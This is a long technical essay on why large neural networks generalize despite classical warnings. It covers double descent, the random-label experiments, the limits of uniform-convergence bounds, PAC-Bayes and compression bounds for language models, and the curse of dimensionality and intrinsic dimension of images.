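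If longer training raises effective complexity, a single large network should cross the threshold during training, and in experiments this happened. For a large ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. With 10% noise, some networks ended with test error below its first minimum, so stopping when the error started to rise would have missed the best result. For medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, test error followed the classical U over time, and stopping early was right. All the clear peaks over training time came from runs with label noise.

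The conjecture also implies that more data can make a model worse, because extra examples can push a model that was well past the threshold back to the peak in test error. Some transformers translated German to English worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000. Five-layer image networks of certain sizes did no better with four times as many examples.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, showed that adding training examples can increase test error in linear models too. For a model with 105 features, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the formulas above give an excess error of 0.76 with 50 examples, 6.30 with 100 and 0.28 with 200.

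The peak in real networks seems to come largely from variance, as in the linear case. When Nakkiran and colleagues combined the predictions of five ResNets by vote, accuracy improved most near the peak, where the individual networks disagreed most. They thought label noise was not essential and stood in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to represent.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the curve for a ResNet-18 and a linear model side by side and argues that double descent has little to do with deep learning specifically. He notes that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can specify them. Research on double descent is still active. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent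 for independent bell-curve features, notes that such features are often of little practical use, and then relaxes the assumption. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) analyzes the curve using information theory, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images from noise.

### When regularization removes the peak

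All these peaks come from models trained until they fit the data exactly, or nearly so. Regularization, meaning any technique that discourages a close fit or large weights, can remove them. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and Hastie and colleagues derived its error for the best choice of penalty. In the worked example, their large-sample formula gives an error of 0.37 at 95 features, 0.39 at 100 and 0.41 at 105, so the peak vanishes. At 200 features the error is 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the minimum-norm solution. The user can find practically the same penalty without knowing the signal or the noise, by leaving out one training example at a time and checking how well a model fitted to the others predicts it.

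A well-chosen penalty always beats an exact fit when the features are equal and independent, but not in general. In the model with a few hidden variables, the best penalty for very large models is zero, even though the data are noisy. The measurement errors in the features already restrain the weights, so an additional penalty makes predictions worse.

Stopping training early works much like a ridge penalty and usually removes the peak in networks as well. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, says that the peak appears in networks trained without early stopping or regularization. Nakkiran and colleagues report one case, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where a peak remained even when training stopped at the best point for each network. They never saw more data hurt performance under ideal early stopping.

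For this reason, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* questions how much double descent matters in practice. It notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, but credits the discovery with prompting researchers to re-examine basic assumptions about deep learning. Both points seem fair, since a practitioner with a well-regularized model may never see the peak, but the second descent refutes the rule that test error must keep rising once a model has enough parameters to fit its data.

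### Sightings from 1989 onwards

Belkin and colleagues briefly discussed why double descent "may have been historically overlooked". In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a letter to the same journal, Loog, Viering and colleagues replied that it had not been overlooked and listed earlier observations of it.

The oldest result in the letter dates from 1989, three years before Geman and colleagues published their critique. Vallet and two co-authors trained classifiers with minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. They varied the number of examples instead of the number of features, and found that the error peaked where the two were equal. They also showed that regularization helped. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved for certain very large models that the error falls as soon as one moves away from the peak.

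Robert Duin, a pattern recognition researcher, and Marina Skurichina reported in 1998 that adding purely random features can improve a classifier at the peak. The formula for linear regression predicts the same effect. With 100 examples and 105 useful features, the excess error in the worked example is 6.30. Adding 95 useless features reduces it to 0.75, because the noise is spread across more features. In 2000, Duin published curves for real data in which error fell, peaked and fell again as the number of features grew. Loog and colleagues consider these curves quite similar to the 2019 ones.

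Breiman had come close even earlier. According to Belkin, Hsu and Xu, he and David Freedman analysed the same bell-curve regression model in 1983 but derived the formula only for up to n features, which gave them the rising half of the peak. In 1995, Breiman asked why networks with so many parameters did not overfit.

Loog and colleagues accept that the 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues went well beyond the early work, which mostly concerned a single linear method. Belkin and colleagues found the pattern in neural networks and random forests and treated it as general. Specialists knew about the peak before 2019, but it had not reached the textbooks or changed what most researchers expected of large models.

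### Why did it take so long?

To see the whole curve, a researcher has to compare models of the same kind on both sides of the threshold. Belkin and colleagues point out that few people had a reason to do this. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used more flexible methods almost always regularized them, which hides the peak. Even the random-wave model, which crosses the threshold easily, was invented as a faster substitute for kernel machines. It is faster only when there are far fewer waves than examples, so researchers had little reason to go past the threshold.

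Neural networks could cross the threshold, but practitioners normally stopped training when the error on held-out examples stopped improving. Small networks also gave erratic results, which could mask a peak. The peak is also narrow. In the worked example, the excess error is above 1 only between about 80 and 134 features. Someone who tried 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 features would have measured excess errors of 0.03, 0.26, 0.75 and 0.93, and reported a steady rise, as the textbooks predicted. In a problem that favours large models, testing equally few sizes could suggest a steady fall.

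The popularity of support vector machines probably contributed to the delay. Loog and colleagues note that linear support vector machines showed no peak in Duin's experiments, and theory gives the same result for a closely related method. So the method many researchers adopted in the late 1990s was one of the few that would not have shown them the curve. Reports of the peak were also scattered across physics journals and specialist pattern recognition meetings, where machine learning researchers were less likely to see them.

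But wider reading alone might not have changed many forecasts. The early work concentrated on the peak, a defect that researchers could avoid with regularization or a different number of features. In the simplest linear models, the error after the second descent is still well above that of a good small model, as the table shows. A researcher who knew those results in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that very large models were less bad than moderately large ones. To expect them to be the best, that researcher would also have needed to know that real data contain many weak, overlapping features, and that gradient descent tends to find a smooth fit when many fits are possible.

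## Was the theory wrong, or was it misread?

A few years before double descent got its name, an experiment made theorists doubt that capacity could explain why large networks predict well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" throughout training. The networks fit these labels, which they could do only by memorizing them, because random labels contain no pattern.

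Most of the tests used the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The networks below trained without dropout, a penalty on large weights or altered copies of the pictures:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
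| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, every network got about 10% of the test pictures right, no better than guessing. Memorizing these labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones, and the researchers did not have to change the step sizes.

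They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures. A larger network, Inception V3, memorized 95.20% of the random labels, again without any tuning. When trained on the true labels with no precautions against overfitting, it recognized 59.80% of the test pictures at the first guess. The usual precautions raised that to 77.84%, so the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. Even with dropout and a weight penalty switched on, it still memorized 91.18% of the random labels.

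The networks could also fit pictures made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They must have been learning the real pattern while memorizing the random labels. Only the small AlexNet, when trained with a weight penalty, failed to fit random labels.

### Why capacity cannot explain the difference

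The small Inception network makes no training errors with either true or random labels. Its test error is about 14% with true labels and 90% with random labels, so the gap between training and test error rises from about 14 to 90 percentage points.

The network's VC dimension, or any other measure of what it can represent, can't alone explain the small gap, because it is the same in both runs. A theorem that uses such a measure to bound the gap for any source of data gives the same bound both times. Since that bound must hold in both runs, it has to be at least 90 points, which doesn't help explain a gap of 14. Only the labels changed between the runs, so the explanation has to involve the labels.

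Zhang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two more refined tools. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can match coin-flip labels on the actual training inputs. A model that can match any labels gets the maximum score of 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. Uniform stability measures the most a training method's predictions can change when one training example is swapped, and it doesn't depend on what the labels are either.

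They also proved that memorizing does not take an especially large network. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any outputs to any n examples with d inputs each. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, have 2,352 inputs each, so 102,352 weights would be enough. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

The experiment did not contradict the VC bound, which for networks of this size was already far above 1. It was also consistent with bounds that depend on the function a network has actually learned, such as Bartlett's 1996 theorem about the size of the weights, since networks trained on real labels might have smaller weights than those trained on random labels. But small weights cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2%.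 When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, which pick out local patterns at several scales, the error halved, although the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390.

### The limits of uniform convergence

Many theorists responded with bounds based on the weights of the trained network. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter tested two of these bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST. Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the error by about 45% but multiplied the bounds by about 2.6 or more. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. In these experiments the weights were updated after every example,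 and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. It guarantees that training error and test error are close for every function in a set at once. Theorists can shrink the set by leaving out functions that training never produces, and many hoped this would eventually give useful bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which leaving out all of those functions still doesn't give a useful bound.

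In their example, each input has a short part that indicates its class, +1 or −1, and a very long part that is noise. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its class. Its weights then contain the signal and the noise from every training example. For a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the right answer. With 1,000 examples and a million noise values per input, the new noise typically contributes only about 1 in either direction because it is unrelated to the stored noise, so the classifier is nearly always right.

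For a training input, the stored noise matches the input's noise and adds about 32 more towards the right answer. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes that contribution to about −32. The total is then about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these reversed examples wrong.

The reversed data set was as likely to be drawn as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the set on nearly every data set that could be drawn. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed data, where its error is 100% although its test error is close to zero. The bound must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between these two errors, even if the set contains only classifiers that training produces.

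A neural network with 100,000 hidden units behaved the same way when trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all of them wrong, even with about 60,000 points. They conjectured that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small bulges around the training examples, where new inputs rarely fall.

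These are constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization. A bound may also succeed for a compressed or otherwise modified network, perhaps because modifying it removes the bulges.

### Ceilings and forecasts

The classical theorems are true, but they guarantee almost nothing about large networks. The most charitable account of the 1990s is that readers mistook upper bounds on error for predictions of it. Telgarsky observes in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* that the field's negative results all seem to consider worst-case behaviour, while in practice the model may have low complexity and the data may be reasonable.

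By the early 1990s, physicists had another approach based on statistical mechanics, which describes the typical behaviour of systems with many parts. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, point out that this approach can estimate a learning method's typical error instead of setting an upper limit on its worst-case error. The two results differ substantially in one of the models they discuss.

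A teacher model multiplies 1,000 random inputs by weights of +1 or −1 and classifies by the sign of the sum. A student model is trained to find weights of the same kind that reproduce the teacher's answers on 1,500 examples. There are 2^1000 possible students. The guarantee for a finite number of functions, with δ = 0.05, gives √((693 + 3.7)/3,000) = 0.48. It therefore guarantees only that a student that fits every example has an error below 48%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

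The typical error can be found by counting the wrong students that still fit the examples. About 10^179 students differ from the teacher in 146 weights. Each is wrong on about a quarter of all inputs, so it fits any one example with a probability of 0.75. After 1,000 examples, about 10^54 of them still fit. After 1,500, the expected number is below 10^−8. The expected numbers at other error rates are also tiny. Almost certainly, then, only the teacher's own weights still fit and the test error is zero, so the ceiling of 48% was correct but useless as a forecast.

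This kind of calculation needs strong assumptions about where the data come from, and Martin and Mahoney offer only a qualitative account of deep networks. They also found the random-label result not so easy to reproduce. Still, anyone who wanted a forecast in 1995 could have looked for one in this literature.

Textbooks suggested using loose bounds only to rank models, but this also failed for large networks. In many cases, VC bounds rank a wider network below a narrower one even though the wider one predicts better.

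### Parameter count as the wrong measure

In the table of random-label results, the small Inception and the network with three hidden layers have nearly the same number of parameters, but Inception classifies 86% of test images correctly, compared with 52% for the other network. Wilson calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity" in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Specialists in the 1990s knew this in principle, since Vapnik's own support vector machines worked with millions of features.

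The textbook U-shaped curve may even hold if model complexity is measured better. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) describes earlier work with colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. When they replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number, which reflects roughly how strongly predictions depend on individual training outcomes, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

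Defending the trade-off by counting effective parameters makes it much less useful as advice. A designer can count a model's parameters before training, but the effective number depends on the data and the fitting method. If a huge model succeeds, a defender of the trade-off can always say that it was effectively small.

### Old inputs and new inputs

Curth also argues that many textbook intuitions come from a different task. Statisticians often studied how well a model would predict fresh noisy outcomes at its training inputs, whereas machine learning researchers test on new inputs.

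The difference between training inputs and new inputs matters even for nearest neighbours. Suppose the true value at x is 10x, and there are two training examples without noise, at x = 0 and x = 1. At the training input x = 0, copying the nearest example gives the right answer, 0, while averaging both gives 5. The more complex method, with one neighbour, therefore has less bias, as in the textbook account. At a new input, x = 0.4, the right answer is 4. The nearest example gives 0, which is off by 4, and the average gives 5, which is off by 1, so averaging has less bias. If the data were noisy, averaging would also have lower variance, so there would be no trade-off between bias and variance at this input.

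Curth found the same thing in a simulation with 100 training examples and five inputs. At the training inputs, bias rose steadily with the number of neighbours. At new inputs, bias was lowest for an intermediate number. There, averaging over ten neighbours, which is the simpler method, gave both lower bias and lower variance than using one.

The distinction also affects double descent. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the observed outcome at each training input, including its noise. A new outcome at the same input has its own noise, so the expected squared error is σ² + σ² = 2σ², whatever the model's size. Someone who measures error only at the training inputs will therefore never see a second descent.

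This explains more about statistics textbooks than about the failed predictions. VC theory was always about error on new examples, and Geman and colleagues tested their networks on digits left out of training. In linear regression, testing on new inputs at first strengthens the classical warning, because error near the interpolation threshold is much higher on those inputs.

### Soft preferences and PAC-Bayes

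Wilson thinks the theory needed no rethinking, because some of its older, less famous parts already covered the puzzling results. The classical advice was to rule out complicated functions. He recommends allowing all of them and giving the model a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

Wilson's main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the penalty on the coefficient of x^j is 2^j times its square, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 1,024 on x^10. The fit then uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests on three curves, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15 at every training set size. A penalized polynomial of degree 150 could describe simple data sensibly and also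 fit pure noise perfectly, much as the image networks did.

The matching theorem is a small change to the guarantee for a finite number of functions. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a probability P(h), with all the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

If K functions all get the same probability, ln(1/P(h)) is ln K, which gives almost the same formula as before. But one can also give more probability to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about C × 0.69, plus a small correction. The result then depends on the size of the compressed file rather than on the number of functions the network could have represented.

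CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception takes up about 53 million bits, which puts the ceiling on the gap at 19. That is vacuous, because the gap can't exceed 1. If the trained network could be compressed to 8,000 bits, the ceiling would be 0.24. A network that has memorized random labels typically can't be compressed that far, because recording one of ten labels for each of 50,000 pictures takes about 166,000 bits. Even at that size, the ceiling is 1.07. Unlike VC dimension, this bound can distinguish learning from memorizing.

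David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They extend the idea from single functions to collections of good ones. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, a description of the weights need not be precise, so it takes fewer bits. Wilson reports a 2022 bound that, with at least 95% probability, limits the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

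That bound is much tighter than a VC bound, but image bounds of this quality come from networks whose training the researchers altered heavily to make them compressible. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that, in their constructed examples, even PAC-Bayes bounds become nearly vacuous for the unmodified classifier.

A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem applies to a network that turns out to be simple but does not explain why training produces one. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights in larger networks, so training is more likely to find one. He cites experiments in which drawing weights at random until a network fitted the data gave competitive results. The 2024 comparison of random drawing with stochastic gradient descent suggests otherwise, at least for width, because only gradient descent kept improving as networks got wider. Wilson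 calls larger models' stronger bias toward simplicity an open question.

### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have since extended these bounds to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous ones, but only for variants of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) got much further by counting each token, instead of each document, as an example. That gave them 1.2 trillion examples and non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text. They only had to store its weights at lower precision after training, using two to four bits each.

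At two bits per weight, the model takes up 140 billion bits, and the square root in the formula comes to about 0.2. The bound multiplies that by the range of the error measure to get the penalty it adds to the training error. If the range is 18 bits, which is realistic for this vocabulary, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token. Guessing at random among 32,000 tokens gives an error of 15 bits per token, so a bound a few bits above the training error can still be well below the error from guessing.

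The guarantee covers fresh next tokens after passages in the training data, but not after new passages. Curth describes the same restriction to old inputs in textbook statistics. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different words can follow most passages, so a model cannot do well on this measure by memorizing. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

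A bound can also improve with size. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models that split a computing budget most efficiently between parameters and data. As these models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant, but their errors become less variable and their weights easier to compress, so the bound on the gap shrinks. This is the opposite of the classical warning, even though the formula behind it is closely related to the classical one. But these models have more training tokens than parameters, so they are a less severe test than the image networks of 2016.

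### Does an explanation afterwards count?

Critics object that all these accounts arrived after large networks had succeeded. Computing a compression bound requires training the network and then measuring its compressed size, so the bound does not predict which networks will train or compress well.

The objection became part of a wider argument in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), where Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. They want it to resemble physics, with accurate predictions of average behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. Their best practical example is a method for choosing the step size. With the usual settings, the best step size shrinks as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. The theory of very wide networks gives a way to rescale the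 settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant, and engineers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a larger one.

Simon and colleagues accept that a preference for simple functions captures something important about generalization. But they list as an open problem whether networks minimize any precise measure of complexity, and say researchers have answered this only in very specific settings.

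*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about their argument, objects that learning mechanics has so far mainly been used to produce more research that can "retrodict known empirical phenomena". It grants that rules for scaling step sizes are an exception, but adds that people can also find these rules by experiment or with simple toy models. In a later essay on the random-label experiment, published in April 2026 and narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the same author wrote that the results of Zhang and colleagues had "rocked the field of deep learning theory".

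A few days after the review, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism. After reading more about infinitely wide networks, the reviewer credited one line of that research with steady progress and with predictions that experiments had confirmed. But the reviewer still thought that a full explanation of generalization was far off and that the results of 2016 and 2019 counted heavily against the older approaches.

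Both sides are partly right, but about different questions. Researchers can now use theory to predict some things about training before running it, but nobody has yet derived from first principles how well a given network will predict on a given kind of data.

### What could each view have predicted in 1995?

A good explanation after the fact may still have been no help to a forecaster. Consider a network with far more weights than training examples, as it would have looked in 1995:

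| View | Forecast it would have supported |
|---|---|
| The bounds are only ceilings | None, since the theorems allowed both success and failure |
| Parameter count is the wrong measure | Size alone need not cause failure, but the result depends on properties, such as the size of the weights, that few people had measured |
| Textbook intuitions concern the training inputs | The U-shaped curve might not hold for new inputs, but what would replace it was unclear |
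| A soft preference for simple functions is enough | A huge model can succeed if its preferences suit the data, but nobody knew whether backpropagation supplied them |
| Theory explains only afterwards | None, so the only way to find out was to train larger networks |

None of these views supports the confident forecast of failure. The view about soft preferences comes closest to a forecast of success, and some people already held it. Wilson quotes the physicist David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians by then commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Radford Neal, another Bayesian, was working out what networks with infinitely many hidden units would compute. But Bayesians state their preferences explicitly before seeing the data. In an ordinary network, any preference for simple functions was a side effect of the design and the training method, and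 the theory did not indicate whether that preference would be a good one.

Experiments offered more guidance than the theorems. By 1991, Martin and Pittman had found that their oversized networks for reading digits predicted no worse than smaller ones. A forecaster who treated the theorems as uninformative and relied on results like these would have expected larger networks to keep working on similar tasks. That forecast would have been better than the textbook one, but it gave no particular reason to expect that networks would one day recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

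## Why did the curse of dimensionality not stop neural networks?

The curse of dimensionality was a better reason for pessimism than the capacity bounds were. It rests on a still-valid theorem that gives a lower bound on the error of every method, including neural networks. But the bound applies to the hardest function in a very broad class, and according to most explanations of the networks' success, real tasks are much easier.

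*Emerging trends* (Church, 2022) recounts how the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the phrase "curse of dimensionality". Bellman argued that nobody could exhaustively search a grid over many variables, and recommended his own method, dynamic programming, which exploits a problem's structure. The original curse was therefore an argument against brute force, and it never applied to high-dimensional problems with structure.

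### A floor for every method

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved the standard version for learning from examples. Suppose the true function has d input variables and s derivatives of limited size, and the examples contain noise. With n examples, the best achievable squared error (leaving out the noise itself) shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

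If s = 2, meaning that the function's slope changes gradually, the exponent is −4/(4 + d), so halving the error takes 2^((4 + d)/4) times as many examples. That is 2.4 times as many with one variable and 16 times as many with 12. With 256 variables, the number of pixels in the images that Geman and colleagues used in 1992, it is 2^65, or about 37 billion billion, times as many.

The rate comes from how much the function can vary without the examples revealing it. If we divide the input space into small cubes with sides of length h, the function can have a bump of height about h^s in each cube without breaking the limit on its derivatives. Roughly n × h^d examples fall into each cube, and averaging them reduces the variance of the noise to about 1/(n × h^d). If the squared height of the bump, h^(2s), is smaller than that, nobody can tell from the data whether the bump points up or down. The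 largest bump that can go undetected is the one for which the two quantities are equal. Solving for h gives a squared height of n^(−2s/(2s + d)), which is Stone's rate.

The same ambiguity affects every method, so this is a true lower limit, unlike a VC bound. But the function that attains it has an unrelated bump in every cube. Cutting the range of each of 256 pixels in half produces 2^256 cubes, and no recognition task consists of that many unrelated facts. The theorem shows that no method can do better on *all* functions with two derivatives, but it doesn't show how fast a method will learn to recognize digits.

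Extra smoothness also weakens the curse. With 256 variables and 128 derivatives, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes only four times as many examples.

### Do images have few dimensions?

The most popular explanation is that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. A standard test set contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. The pictures differ only in the camera's position, which has two coordinates, and the direction of the light, which has one. They should therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface within the 4,096-dimensional space of possible pictures, which makes their intrinsic dimension three.

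Theorists have proved that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface, suitable methods learn at a rate that depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of input variables. The remaining step is to measure that dimension for real data.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a space of k dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance to the power k. If doubling the distance includes four times as many neighbours, the data look two-dimensional, and if it includes 32 times as many, they look five-dimensional. The estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours were used. Each ImageNet picture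 contains 150,528 numbers.

Pope and colleagues also tested whether the dimension affects how many examples a classifier needs. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, to make pictures of two breeds of dog, basenjis and beagles. By fixing most of the numbers, they could limit how many ways the pictures varied. When they raised the count of free numbers from 16 to 128, a classifier needed more examples to reach the same test error. Changing the size of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, while keeping 128 free numbers, made little difference. They enlarged the pictures by copying pixels, which adds no information, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. On real data sets, classifiers mostly needed more examples when the estimated dimension was higher, and Pope and colleagues concluded that dimension was one factor among several.

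The experiment with the generator is convincing because the researchers controlled the dimension directly. The estimates for real images are much less reliable. In 100 dimensions, doubling the distance from a point should multiply the number of neighbours by 2^100, and no data set has that many, so the curse of dimensionality also affects attempts to measure dimension. When the researchers checked the method on 10,000 generated pictures, it estimated about 20 to 32 dimensions whether 64 or 128 numbers were free to vary.

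Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, instead estimated the dimension using a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. If one adds a little noise to a picture, the model's correction points almost straight back towards the surface on which real pictures lie. Repeating this many times shows all the directions that lead off the surface, and the number of directions left over is the surface's dimension. On artificial pictures known to have 100 dimensions, this method gave 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbour method gave between 34 and 40. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14 for the whole data set.

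These differences matter a great deal for the theorem. If functions have two derivatives and the intrinsic dimension replaces the number of inputs, the estimates imply the following:

| Dimension | Source of the number | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate | 19 times |
| 26 | CIFAR-10, their highest estimate | 180 times |
| 43 | ImageNet, their highest estimate | 3,400 times |
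| 152 | The digit 9, Stanczuk and colleagues | 550 billion times |

Later estimates of intrinsic dimension still disagree. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates for the digit 1 that range from 7.9 to 84.7 depending on the method. Even for the sculpted face, they range from 3.5 to 25.7. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that only the source of the data has an intrinsic dimension, not a finite data set drawn from it, because any finite set of points fits many possible surfaces.

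Some of the extra dimensions may be irrelevant to the task. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates 97 dimensions for MNIST at full size but only 30 for digits shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. A person can still read most digits at that size, so many of the 97 probably describe details that a classifier can ignore, such as the exact grey of a stroke's edge.

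Even the lowest estimates of the data's dimension don't fully explain how fast networks learn. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on MNIST, halving the test error took about five times as many examples. With 13 dimensions, Stone's rate would require 19 times as many. The comparison is rough, since the theorem concerns squared error and the experiments measured how many digits were misread, but it suggests that recognizing digits is easier than learning the worst-case function on a surface of the same low dimension.

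Low intrinsic dimension also can't explain why networks beat older methods. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that nearest-neighbour prediction benefits from it too. If low dimension alone explained the networks' success, nearest neighbours on raw pixels should have done about as well as deep networks on ImageNet, and they didn't.

### Functions with simpler structure

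Other explanations concern the function to be learned instead of the inputs. Andrew Barron's 1994 bound seemed to support the classical warning about size, but his *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993) gave a more hopeful result. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves. If C is the sum of each wave's strength multiplied by its frequency, Barron proved that a network with one hidden layer of N units can approximate the function with a squared error at most proportional to C²/N, whatever the number of inputs.

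He compared this with methods that add up N features chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of polynomials. For the worst function with the same C, their squared error shrinks no faster than N^(−2/d). With d = 256 inputs, a network needs twice as many units to halve its guaranteed error, while fixed features may need 2^128 times as many. The network has the advantage because its units can be adapted to the function.

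However, C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Barron's smoothness condition guarantees that C is finite for a function of 256 variables only if the function has 130 derivatives. With 130 derivatives, Stone's formula gives an exponent of about −1/2, close to the rate that Barron later proved for networks trained on finite data. The two results are consistent, and Barron avoided the curse by excluding the difficult functions. Church describes similar, more recent work by the mathematician Weinan E, whose bound also does not depend on the number of inputs. E's bound applies only to networks with two layers of weights, and it covers only how well they could approximate the function, not whether training would succeed.

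*Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) considers functions built from small parts. For example, one function might combine inputs 1 and 2, another might combine inputs 3 and 4, and further functions might combine the results in pairs until a single number remains. With 256 inputs, this takes 255 functions of two variables. If each has two derivatives, a deep network wired in the same pattern can approximate the whole to within 0.1 using 2,550 units, up to a constant factor. The corresponding guarantee for a network with one hidden layer requires about 10^128 units.

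*Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proved a similar result for the number of examples needed to learn a function made of simpler parts. Apart from logarithmic factors, how fast the error falls as examples are added depends on how many variables each part has, not on how many the whole function has. It seems plausible that image recognition works this way, since edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects, but this is a conjecture because nobody has written down the parts of the function that recognizes a dog.

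### Learned features and fixed kernels

Theorists also explained why kernel methods might suffer more from the curse than networks do. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) studied Gaussian kernel machines, whose prediction for an input depends mainly on nearby training examples. Its clearest case was parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so an input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. The paper proved that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(d−1) examples to compute the parity of d bits, or more than 500,000 for 20 bits.

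A small network can represent parity, but training may not find the right weights. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks to compute the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, and with 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing (*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, 2017). Parity is built from two-variable parts, so this result also shows that simple parts don't guarantee successful training. The 2005 proof established a weakness of local kernels but didn't show that networks avoid it in practice.

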